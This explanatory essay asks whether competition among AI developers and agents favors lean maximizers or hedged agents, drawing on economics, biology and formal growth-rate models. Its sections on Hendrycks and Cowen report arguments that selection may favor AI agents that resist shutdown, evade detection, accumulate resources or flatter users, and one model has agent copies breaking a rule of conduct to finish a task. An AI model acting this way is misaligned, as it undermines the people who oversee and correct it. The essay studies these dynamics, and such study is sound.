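# Does competition among AI developers and agents favor lean maximizers or hedged heuristics?

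## Lean and hedged agents, and why competition might favor either

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) copy the systems that perform well and drop the ones that do not. Customers renew one subscription and cancel another, and a firm whose agents lose too much money goes bankrupt. Selection is any process that copies some systems and drops others because of how they performed. Economists have argued for decades over whether selection leaves only firms that maximize profit. AI raises the related question of whether competition favors agents that do best in ordinary times or agents that give up some gain to get through a shock, meaning a rare event that causes large losses to agents unprepared for it. The lean maximizer, at one extreme, is an agent that pursues a single objective as hard as it can and keeps no reserve against rare losses. The hedged heuristic, at the other, is a simple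 rule or bundle of rules that gives up some gain in normal times to limit losses in bad ones.

Suppose two competing manufacturers use software agents to buy the same component. The first agent always orders from the cheapest supplier. The second places a fifth of its orders with a more expensive supplier to keep that source open, which raises its average cost by 3 percent. As long as the cheap supplier delivers, the first manufacturer can undercut the second, and anyone choosing between the agents on last year's results would pick the first. If the cheap supplier's factory burns down, the first manufacturer may have nothing to sell for months, while the second still has some supply and a partner it can ask for more. Which agent competition favors depends on how often such fires happen, whether the second manufacturer is still in business when one does, and how many other firms run the first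 agent with the same supplier.

### Reserves and maximizing are separate matters

The comparison runs two distinctions together. One concerns reserves, such as spare capital, a spare supplier or a limit on the size of any bet. The other concerns how an agent reaches its decisions: a maximizer scores its options against an objective and takes the highest, while a rule-follower applies a fixed procedure. The first purchasing agent could be either. Perhaps it estimated the full cost of every order, including the chance of a fire, and found the cheapest supplier best each time. Perhaps it only sorts a list by price. Nobody could tell from the order book. All four combinations exist:

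| | Maximizes an objective | Follows a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Lean** | A bettor who maximizes expected money | A trading rule that puts all its capital into whichever stock rose most last month |
| **Hedged** | A bettor who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth | A purchasing agent that always gives a fifth of its orders to a second supplier |

Suppose each of the two bettors can repeatedly stake any part of their wealth on a coin that lands in their favor 60 percent of the time at even odds. Each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average, so the bettor who maximizes expected money stakes everything each round and loses it all on the first bad toss. The other bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so that bettor never stakes everything and does best by staking a fifth of current wealth each round. Both are maximizers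 in the full sense, and the second hedges because of what it maximizes. Evidence that competition produces maximizers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it produces lean ones.

### Expected utility and the exploitation argument

Much of the expectation that capable AI will maximize something comes from decision theory. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the theory with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Half of 10 minus half of 4 gives an expected monetary value of £3. Expected utility has the same form, with two replacements. Utilities, numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, take the place of money, and credences, the agent's own degrees of belief, take the place of objective chances. The expected utility of an act *a* is

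EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*ₐ), summed over all possible states *s* of the world,

where Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in the state *s* and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens in that state if the agent does *a*.

Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions will act as if it maximized such a sum, regardless of its internal workings. It must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). If it prefers A to B, it must still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome (independence). Finally, it must give up a sure outcome for a gamble between a better and a worse one if the risk of the worse one is small enough, and refuse if that risk is large enough (continuity).

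The usual argument that an AI system would meet these conditions is that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. An agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the apple it started with, having lost three pence. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed arguments of this kind about AI. According to this reasoning, developers will put great effort into making systems competent, and competition will remove systems that waste money, so those that remain will behave like expected-utility maximizers.

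Bales rejects the argument at every step. No one has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent merely because it violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of disaster, and the same penny to remove a 0.01 percent risk or any smaller one. This is extreme hedging and may be wasteful, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. A bettor who maximizes the logarithm of wealth treats ruin the same way and will accept no chance of it.

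He also doubts that competition removes exploitable agents. Many company boards decide by majority vote, and a board of three directors, each with perfectly consistent preferences, can still prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Firms with such boards survive in highly competitive markets, presumably because the weakness does little harm or because voting has benefits that outweigh it. Perfect consistency also takes effort that could have gone into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better, and exact maximization becomes computationally intractable once an agent describes the world in fine detail. Finally, Bales objects that expected utility on its own rules out no behavior, since even the fruit trader counts as a maximizer if its utilities change with the time of day.

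These objections still allow a weaker claim, that optimization pushes agents toward approximate maximization, especially in the situations they are most likely to meet. This matters for hedging because rare shocks are the situations agents are least likely to meet, so competition could improve how they act in ordinary times but hardly change how they act in a crisis. The exploitation argument doesn't favor lean agents over hedged ones either. Neither bettor has circular preferences, so the fruit swindle wouldn't work on either of them.

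### Alchian, Friedman and the firms that survive

Economists had earlier made a similar argument about firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) began with a choice much like that of the two purchasing agents, between an action with a higher average profit but a wide spread of possible outcomes and one with a lower average but a narrow spread. Alchian argues that it makes no sense to ask which action "maximizes profit", because each has a distribution of possible outcomes and only one will occur. Under competition, firms that realize positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led them there.

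Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. An observer who knows where the stations are can predict which travelers will keep going, even though none of them planned their route. If the stations move to another road, any travelers who happened to pick that road will keep going instead.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, that economists may treat firms as if they maximized returns even if no manager has ever calculated a marginal cost. He reasoned, in a passage quoted at length in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), that businesses whose conduct happens to match the informed maximization of returns will prosper and expand, and the rest will lose resources. Alchian left more room for luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which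 two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is back to even. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long life, or a lean agent's five good years, is therefore poor evidence of foresight unless one also knows how many started and what risks they took.

Friedman's version holds in some models and fails in others. Blume and Easley studied an economy in which firms grow only out of retained earnings, and found that profit maximizers drive out less profitable firms whose owners are equally patient. But everyone in that model foresees prices perfectly, so a reserve would be useless. When they added capital markets and let investors disagree about which firms were profitable, mistaken investors could keep non-maximizing firms in business indefinitely.

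Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, added random earnings and bankruptcy and reached nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. Their profit maximizer seeks the largest expected sum of discounted payouts to investors. Because extra capital brings diminishing returns, the firm stops building its reserve at a certain level and pays out everything it earns beyond that. Given enough time, a run of losses is practically certain to use up this capped reserve and bankrupt the firm. A firm that pays out a steady amount below its average earnings can keep building its reserve, so it has a positive chance of surviving forever. It can also find investors, as long as the return they demand is lower than the best return available from the most productive firms. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximize profit.

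The profit maximizer in this model is not completely lean, since it holds some capital and takes fewer risks when close to bankruptcy. It is certain to fail eventually because its reserve is limited. But this result concerns the very long run, and the maximizer could dominate for a long time before it fails.

In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) had groups of four people invest money for shares of a prize worth 100 laboratory dollars, with each share proportional to the player's investment. After every round there was a 10 percent chance that a newcomer would replace one player. In one version the newcomer replaced the round's lowest earner, and in the other a player chosen at random. If all four maximized profit, each would invest 18.75. If all four tried to beat the group average, which protects a player from removal under selection, each would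 invest 25. Players under selection invested close to 25 on average, while players facing random removal often invested far more than either figure and earned less. Investing exactly 25 also guarantees at least the average payoff of the other players, whatever they do, so a player under selection could be almost safe from removal by following a fixed rule. The contest contained no rare shocks, so the experiment bears on maximizing versus rule-following but does not test the value of holding reserves.

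### Slack in quiet years

Industries have often faced the problem of reserves. In March 2000, a fire at a Philips semiconductor plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico, interrupted chip supplies to the mobile phone makers Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia quickly found other sources. Ericsson had cut back on alternative suppliers to save money, had no substitute for some of the parts, and lost months of sales. The next year it merged its handset business into a joint venture with Sony, though the business also had other troubles.

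American corn is a case with better numbers. Producing hybrid seed used to require crews to pull the tassels off plants by hand so that the plants could not pollinate themselves. From the early 1960s, seed companies saved that expense by breeding in Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a trait that prevents the plant from producing fertile pollen. By 1970, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, about 85 to 90 percent of the country's corn carried it. Nobody knew at the time the trait was introduced that it also made the plants unusually susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease. In 1970 the blight spread from Florida to Minnesota in a single season. The harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15 percent, short of a forecast of 4.8 billion, though drought accounted for part of the shortfall.

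Plant scientists still disagree about the lesson. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) attributes the epidemic to over-reliance on one type of seed. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) describes it as an unusually unlucky result of a sensible improvement. The disagreement has limited bearing on selection, because on either view a seed company that kept its tassel-pulling crews through the 1960s would have paid more every year without any benefit until 1970.

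The epidemic lasted one year. In 1971 growers planted more resistant seed than anyone had expected. Bauer found that a larger share of it went to the areas the blight had hit hardest, while growers in areas that had escaped serious damage planted more of the susceptible kind. Growers responded to their own losses, and they could do so because resistant seed still existed. Even then, Bauer credits cool, dry weather more than the change of seed for the mildness of the disease in 1971.

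### What may be different about AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection will shape AI systems too, but it may work differently than it does for firms or crops, partly because of how models are copied. Alchian's firms imitate each other imperfectly, and their mistakes are sometimes improvements, but a developer who copies a trained model gets exactly the same policy at very little cost. The copies and successors that inherit one policy form a lineage, such as the deployed instances of one model family. A successful lineage can fill a market without producing the variety that put a few of Alchian's travelers on the other road.

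A generation, one cycle of copying and dropping, may also last only the few months between model releases. Short generations let developers correct a weakness soon after a shock exposes it, but they also let lean agents displace hedged ones during a shorter calm period. The lineage with the highest long-run growth rate eventually outnumbers the others. That rate is the average logarithm of the lineage's growth factor per generation, so one near-total loss can outweigh many good generations. Biologists use the term bet hedging for accepting lower average success in exchange for less variation between generations.

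A base model is a large trained model on which developers build many different products and agents. Competing companies that use the same base model may share a hidden weakness, as competing brands of hybrid corn did. Such a weakness creates shared risk, which affects all copies at once, so adding copies does not spread the risk, whereas independent risk affects each copy separately and its losses average out over many copies. When many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems, they form a monoculture. Counting the agents in a monoculture overstates its safety. The effective number of agents corrects for this by giving the number of fully independent agents whose average would vary as much as that of the real, correlated population. A thousand purchasing agents built on one base model might have an effective number of ten.

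Timing may matter most, because selection can remove an unprepared agent only after a shock has exposed it. Until then, its record looks better than a hedged rival's. Corn growers lost about a seventh of one harvest and could buy different seed the following spring. With AI, the first serious shock may come after the hedged alternatives have gone out of business, or it may do more damage than the next generation can repair.

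## Working out what is copied and what is discarded

Suppose an AI trading agent loses its user's savings. The user may rewrite its instructions, cancel the subscription or go bankrupt, and the company that sold the agent may lose so many customers that it closes. The base model will probably survive, because other companies still build on it. Whether competition favors lean or hedged agents therefore depends on what it copies and what it discards, which differs at the level of instructions, users, companies and base models.

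### Five levels of selection

| Level | What varies | What the next generation inherits | What counts as success | Who chooses | Rough length of a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates in training | The numbers inside one model | All the parameters, slightly adjusted | A better score on the training objective | An algorithm that the developer sets up | Seconds to minutes |
| Checkpoints and model families | Whole trained models | Parameters, architecture, data or training recipe | Test results, running costs, sales | The developer | Months to a year |
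| Prompts and tools | Instructions and software around a fixed model | The text and code, usually with edits | Results and cost per task | The company building the product, or an automatic search | Minutes to weeks |
| Deployed agents | Complete agents working for particular users | The agent's configuration | Renewal, profit, solvency | Users and creditors | Weeks to a year |
| Developing firms | Products, prices, contracts, capital | Staff, code, data and routines | Revenue and investment | Customers, investors and regulators | Years |

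Parameter updates resemble evolution least, because training usually adjusts one model repeatedly instead of choosing among many. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares training to the development of a single organism. It compares evolution to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which finished models to use, copy or ban.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats whole trained models and their lineages as the things that evolve. A developer can make a successor by starting from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's parameters, and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on narrower data. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an older one's outputs, or retrain with a different architecture, dataset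 or objective. The choice affects whether hedging is passed on, because a fine-tuned copy starts with all its parent's habits, while a retrained model may lose a cautious habit that nobody thought to test for. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that firms also borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested selection among prompts in isolation. They gave 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 one arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an agent whose prompt was a reworded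 copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In one of the two markets they ran, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent where errors cost money. In the market where tokens cost money, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent as average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. An agent that wrote 309 tokens there lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth. Later prompts contained orders such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents couldn't have planned this, because nobody had told them about payments or bankruptcy and they had no memory of earlier rounds. Accuracy fell because the model calculates better when it writes out its steps, and prompts that let it do so cost more to run. The same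 market would presumably remove any other precaution that uses tokens, even one that might be valuable in a crisis.

For comparison, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version without payments in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. Turnover was almost the same as in the token market, but on average 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived to the end, compared with 1.3 in the token market. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. A high replacement rate therefore doesn't show strong selection unless replacement depends on performance.

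Intensity of selection is the term that Hammond and colleagues use for how quickly agents adopt the successful behavior of their peers, or how quickly users and developers take up some agents and drop others. A common formula in evolutionary game theory gives the probability that someone comparing agents A and B will choose B as

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_B − π_A))),

where π_A and π_B are the agents' payoffs and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. Take the two purchasing agents from the previous section, one of which pays 3 percent more to keep a second supplier. If β is 0.1 per percentage point, a manufacturer looking at a quiet year picks the cheaper agent 57 percent of the time. If β is 2, it does so 99.8 percent of the time. Researchers can measure this intensity, but Hammond and colleagues caution that the result is typically specific to one population and domain.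 They also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, since agents can compete fiercely in a setting where none of them can adapt.

### From organisms to AI instances

Evolutionary models need a definition of the individual before they can count anything. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, propose the following mapping:

| Term | In biology | In AI |
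|---|---|---|
| Individual | Organism | AI instance: a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model |
| Generation | Lifespan | One cycle of training and deployment, lasting months to a year |
| Offspring | Number of descendants | Instances that continue into the next cycle |
| Type | Heritable behavior | Policy, with designers determining how faithfully it passes on |
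| Systematic risk | Shared environment | Simultaneous failure of shared parameters, data, hardware or infrastructure |
| Environment | Habitat | People, laws, markets, and supplies of energy and chips |

A larger model counts as several individuals, so population size measures computing power. A lineage can grow without gaining customers if its existing customers run it more. Reproduction depends largely on money, because the revenue and attention an instance earns can finance more instances. An AI generation lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 of them fit into one human generation.

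This mapping treats model families as the unit of selection, and Lo and Zhao use it to calculate which policies grow fastest when copies share a risk. It fits prompts less well, because a company may rewrite a prompt many times within one cycle. It also leaves out most of what happens to individual users, whose bankruptcies may barely affect the lineage.

Unlike most organisms, an AI can inherit what its parent learned. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), shows that inherited learning speeds up adaptation if the learning is effective enough, and that agents adapt faster still if they also generate and test variants of themselves. But if the test measures the wrong thing, testing more variants only brings them to the wrong behavior sooner. For example, a test without any shocks is the wrong measure for an agent that must survive rare ones. Selection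 on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out.

The first is variation. Companies, armies and private users will want agents for different purposes and will customize them. Hendrycks adds that variety makes a population more resilient, as it does for crops.

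The second condition is inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention. It requires only some resemblance between one version and the next, not exact copying. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

The third is differential success, meaning that some variants spread faster than others. Useful agents will spread, but so may agents that only appear useful, are hard to switch off, or acquire influence and resources.

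Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. By this he means behavior that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The less constrained agent has more options, so it will generally do better. He also assumes that competition will weaken developers' efforts to select against such behavior. If all this holds, the most influential AI agents will be selfish.

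Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, but they predict little alone, because both sheepdogs and wolves meet them. The conclusion also does not settle whether competition favors lean or hedged agents, since a selfish agent could resist shutdown and accumulate resources as a reserve, or go without a reserve and risk prosecution for a little extra profit.

### Cowen's reply: buyers do the selecting

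In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when biology and economics have so many. Cowen wanted a model to include two simple ideas. One was that people will, at least early on, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The other was that people can set contracts for AIs as they do for human agents. The right contract might get the best possible work from a risk-neutral AI, which cares only about the average result. A risk-averse AI would do too little, and people might stop investing in one that did nothing.

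Risk-neutral agents are the easiest to motivate by contract, but they may also be the most exposed to ruin, because a risk-neutral bettor will stake everything on a favorable coin flip.

Formal models have since appeared. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, represents programs that design their successors as a branching tree and derives criteria for when a program's descendants take over, survive or die out. The model omits how people and AIs respond to each other's behavior, so it doesn't address Cowen's main point. Lo and Zhao's model does include human responses. People can restore AI instances after a failure, and behavior that helps people can spread even though it puts the instances at a disadvantage, but not if people restore helpful and unhelpful instances alike.

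Cowen returned to the subject in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026). A satisfied customer tends to buy the developer's next model, which helps pay for more models of that kind, and may influence other people's choices. Cowen expects this to favor both usefulness and sycophancy, and expects military buyers to favor obedience. He judges the pressures "relatively benign", with the major caveat that evil or mistaken people may misuse the results. He ends by asking, without answering, whether financial models will evolve more like consumer models or military ones.

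Boudry and Friederich defend a similar view with an analogy to domestication. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because breeders controlled which dogs reproduced. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, so domesticated animals are not necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on selection being blind, whereas people still decide which AI systems to develop and release.

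In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologist Viktor Müller and his coauthors Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry draw the same line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. But they are less reassured by human breeders. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that people can judge complex AI systems only by visible behavior, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. This is a serious problem for hedged agents, whose advantage shows only when such failures occur.

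### When the levels pull apart

An agent can ruin its users and still spread if its developer earns money from use. Suppose a trading agent makes 3 percent a month for its user but has a 2 percent chance each month of losing everything. A rival makes a steady 1 percent. The risky agent is slightly worse on average, with an expected monthly growth factor of 0.98 × 1.03 = 1.0094, against 1.01 for the rival. Yet 78 percent of its users avoid a total loss in the first year, and their accounts grow by 43 percent, compared with 13 percent for the rival's users. Anyone who hears only from these users will prefer the risky agent.

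Now suppose the developer charges a monthly fee and has 1,000 users. The agent bankrupts about 20 of them a month and loses those accounts, but its user base still grows if more than 20 new people sign up each month. If the developer charges per trade instead, it earns more from an agent that trades more, even when the extra trades lose users money. These results would change if ruined users could recover their losses from the developer, or if the bad month hit all 1,000 users at once.

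Selection can also favor different traits in prompts and base models. A company that pays by the token has reason to choose prompts that keep answers short, but the developer of the base model earns more from long ones. A model can also stay in use after its developer goes bankrupt. If the firm has published the parameters, anyone with enough computing power can keep running copies.

### Mistaking the firm for the agent

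Probably the most common mistake in reasoning about AI and competition is to infer an agent's traits from which firms survive. An example is the argument that the surviving AI agents will be hedged because firms without reserves go bankrupt. In Dutta and Radner's model, long-lived firms build up capital, but that capital belongs to the firm and not to its software. A rich firm may run lean agents because it can absorb their losses, or it may sell lean agents to customers who can't.

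It is no safer to infer that agents are ruthless because the firms that build them are. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about genes. A cocker spaniel's genes could be called "selfish" because they spread by making dogs that people find cute, but it wouldn't follow that the dog is selfish.

The mistake is easiest to notice when an argument uses evidence about firms to draw a conclusion about agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether a deployed agent system contains a working evolutionary loop. A similar check here is to ask what disappears when a firm fails, and whether the firm would have survived with a different agent. If competitors keep using the same policy, or if the firm failed because of its rent, its bankruptcy is weak evidence about which agents will remain. The inference is much stronger for a small trading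 firm that stakes its own money on one agent's decisions, because a ruinous policy then bankrupts the firm. Even so, another firm can set up the same agent on the same base model a week later.

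## Calculating which agents grow fastest when copies share a risk

Suppose a thousand firms each run a copy of the same trading agent on one base model. In a normal generation, the agent earns enough for the number of copies to grow by 50 percent. Each generation has a 10 percent chance of a shock, in which 95 percent of the copies go out of business. A rival agent keeps a reserve, so its copies grow by only 30 percent in a normal generation but fall by only 20 percent in a shock.

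A growth factor is the number that multiplies a lineage's size from one generation to the next. The lean agent's growth factor is 1.5 without a shock and 0.05 with one, and the hedged agent's is 1.3 without a shock and 0.8 with one. The lean agent's average is higher: 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.355, compared with 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.25 for the hedged agent. Which agent ends up with more copies depends on whether shocks strike the copies one at a time or all together.

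### Averages and logarithms

If risk is independent, each copy has its own 10 percent chance of a shock, and the lineage with the highest average growth factor grows fastest. In a large lineage, about a tenth of the copies suffer a shock in any generation and the rest do well. The lean lineage grows by a factor of about 1.355 per generation and the hedged lineage by about 1.25, so the lean lineage pulls ahead.

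If the copies share the risk, the lean lineage never grows by 1.355. It grows by 1.5 or shrinks to a twentieth. Its size after *t* generations is

Nₜ = N₀ · g₁ · g₂ · … · gₜ,

where N₀ is its starting size and each g is either 1.5 or 0.05. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by *t* gives the average growth per generation:

(1/t) · ln(Nₜ / N₀) = (1/t) · (ln g₁ + ln g₂ + … + ln gₜ).

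By the law of large numbers, the right-hand side approaches the expected value of ln g, which is the long-run growth rate. This rate is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.05 = 0.065 for the lean lineage and 0.9 × ln 1.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.8 = 0.214 for the hedged lineage, so the hedged lineage grows faster under shared risk. In 100 generations with exactly ten shocks, the lean lineage grows about 690-fold and the hedged lineage about 1.9 billion-fold, whatever the order of the shocks.

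The lean lineage's expected size after 100 generations is still about 3,000 times the hedged lineage's. More than two thirds of that expectation comes from the case in which no shock occurs, which has a chance of about 1 in 38,000. In nearly every other case the lean lineage is far behind, because it needs more than seven normal generations to recover from one shock, while the hedged lineage needs less than one.

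| Chance of a shock | Average factor, lean | Average factor, hedged | Long-run rate, lean | Long-run rate, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.486 | 1.295 | 0.371 | 0.258 |
| 5% | 1.428 | 1.275 | 0.235 | 0.238 |
| 10% | 1.355 | 1.250 | 0.065 | 0.214 |
| 20% | 1.210 | 1.200 | −0.275 | 0.165 |

With a 20 percent chance of a shock, the lean agent still has the higher average growth factor, but under shared risk its lineage is heading for extinction. The lean and hedged agents have equal long-run growth rates when the chance of a shock is about 4.9 percent, and equal average growth factors when it is about 21 percent. Between those values, lean agents grow faster if their copies fail separately, and hedged agents grow faster if their copies fail together. Below about 4.9 percent, the lean agent grows faster either way, so shared risk alone does not guarantee that hedged agents have an advantage.

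### Gamblers, seeds and investors

Researchers in several fields arrived at this rule. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives tips that are right with probability q and can bet on them at even odds. The gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run if each bet is a fraction 2q − 1 of it, which is why the careful bettor described earlier bets a fifth of their wealth on a coin with a 60 percent chance of winning. Kelly showed that, with probability one, a gambler who bets this fraction will eventually get ahead of anyone who always bets a different fraction, and stay ahead.

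The logarithm comes from reinvestment and, as Kelly stressed, has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. A gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, with no reinvesting, should make the bet with the highest expected return. Similarly, a company that gives its trading agent the same fresh budget every month and keeps the profits would earn more over time from the lean agent, provided it can still afford the budget after a shock.

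Dan Cohen introduced the idea of bet hedging to biology in 1966 to explain why annual plants leave some of their seeds ungerminated, according to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020). If all of a plant's seeds sprout in the same spring, one drought can kill them all. Similarly, a developer can store a model without running it and bring it back after its competitors fail.

The economist Arthur Robson compared shared and independent risk in 1996, and Robson and Robalino (2025) summarize the argument in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Suppose two types of individual have the same chances of leaving many or few offspring. If the members of one type take those chances independently, that type's growth rate is the logarithm of the average number of offspring. If the members of the other type all share one outcome, its growth rate is the average of the logarithms,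 which is lower whenever the possible outcomes differ.

In their example of this gap, a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of striking a human population each year and kills 97 percent of people when it does. This adds about one percentage point to each person's annual risk of death but lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 points.

Blume and Easley applied the logarithmic criterion to competing investors in 1992, a decade before their work on firms. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) used it to ask what behavior evolution should produce in any population choosing between two actions. They found that evolution should often produce a mixture of the two.

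### The best mixture of lean and hedged copies

Suppose a lineage can pass on a ratio, so that in every generation a share f of its copies are hedged and the rest are lean. Let Hₙ and Hₛ be the hedged copies' growth factors in normal generations and in shocks, let Lₙ and Lₛ be those of the lean copies, and let p be the chance of a shock. If lean copies do better in normal times and hedged copies do better in shocks, the Brennan–Lo formula gives the share of hedged copies that maximizes long-run growth:

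f* = p · Lₙ / (Lₙ − Hₙ) − (1 − p) · Lₛ / (Hₛ − Lₛ).

A result below 0 means no copies should hedge, and a result above 1 means all of them should. For the trading agents, f* = 0.1 × 1.5/0.2 − 0.9 × 0.05/0.75 = 0.75 − 0.06 = 0.69. With 69 percent hedged copies, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.362 in normal generations and shrinks to 0.5675 of its size in a shock. Its long-run growth rate is 0.221, slightly above the 0.214 of a lineage in which every copy hedges. The lean copies add enough growth in normal times to make up for nearly dying out in shocks. With these growth factors, a mixture is best whenever the chance of a shock is between about 0.9 and 14 percent.

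*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that must sometimes choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In its example, the environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20 percent. All copies face the same environment, and those that choose wrongly leave no successors. In the lineage that grows fastest, 80 percent of copies complete the task and 20 percent obey the rule, a pattern called probability matching.

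Each copy in this lineage makes the right choice only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A copy that always completed the task would be right 80 percent of the time, but a lineage of such copies would vanish the first time the environment rewarded obedience. Even a lineage that sends 90 percent of its copies to the task will, after 100 generations, typically be about 1 percent as large as one that sends 80 percent.

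Brennan and Lo think this could explain a habit that has long puzzled psychologists. When people guess the results of a biased coin, they often guess heads at about the rate it comes up, even though they would be right more of the time if they always guessed the likelier side.

Exact matching requires that copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. If a copy that wrongly completes the task instead leaves 10 percent as many successors as a correct copy, the best share of task-completing copies rises from 80 to 89 percent. If it leaves 20 percent as many, the fastest-growing lineage never obeys the rule. A penalty that removes most but not nearly all offenders may therefore produce no hedging.

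Matching also assumes that the copies always share the risk. Brennan and colleagues consider a case in which all copies face the same environment in only half of the generations and separate ones in the rest, and the best share for the task is then 88 percent. For the trading agents, the all-hedged lineage outgrows the all-lean one if the risk is shared in more than about 35 percent of generations and independent in the others. Which agent grows faster can therefore depend on how often real models fail together, which researchers have begun to measure.

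### Hedging inside each copy or across copies

Each copy of the trading agent with a reserve is hedged on its own, so the lineage keeps 80 percent of its size in a shock even if all the copies behave identically. The 69 percent mixture spreads the hedge across copies, so it works only if they behave differently in the same generation.

Suppose instead that all copies in a lineage make the same random choice each generation, with a 69 percent chance of hedging, perhaps because they run on the same model and read the same news. The long-run growth rate is then the weighted average of the two pure rates, 0.69 × 0.214 + 0.31 × 0.065 = 0.168, which is lower than the 0.214 from always hedging. Lo and Zhao prove that if all copies act alike, no random mixture can beat the better of the two pure strategies. The consequences are more severe in the 80/20 example, where a lineage whose copies all made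 the same random choice would have a 32 percent chance of extinction in every generation.

A single copy can sometimes carry out the whole mixture. For example, a trading agent can manage 31 percent of its capital in the lean way and 69 percent in the hedged way. If gains and losses are proportional to capital, every copy then gets the growth factors of the mixed lineage, 1.362 and 0.5675, whether or not the copies act alike. An agent deciding whether to send a confidential document cannot split its choice, because it either sends the document or does not.

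Developers who want to hedge across copies also have to keep restoring the mixture of lean and hedged copies. After several calm generations, the lean copies will have the best records, and there will be more of them than intended. A developer who copies only the best performers will soon have no hedged copies left.

Variety across a whole market has the same weakness. If one company sells only lean agents and another sells only hedged ones, nobody restores the ratio between them. Over the long run, their combined population grows at 0.214, the rate of the better lineage, not the mixture's 0.221. As Brennan and colleagues point out, selection among lineages with fixed behavior also cannot produce the best mixture unless a lineage starts with it.

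### Helping people as a hedge

A reserve can also consist of people's willingness to help. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance can spend everything it earns on replication or give up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to humans. Occasionally a shared failure stops the whole lineage, and instances can't continue until they are restored. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. This targeting accuracy s is 1 if people restore only helpful instances and 0.5 if they make no distinction.

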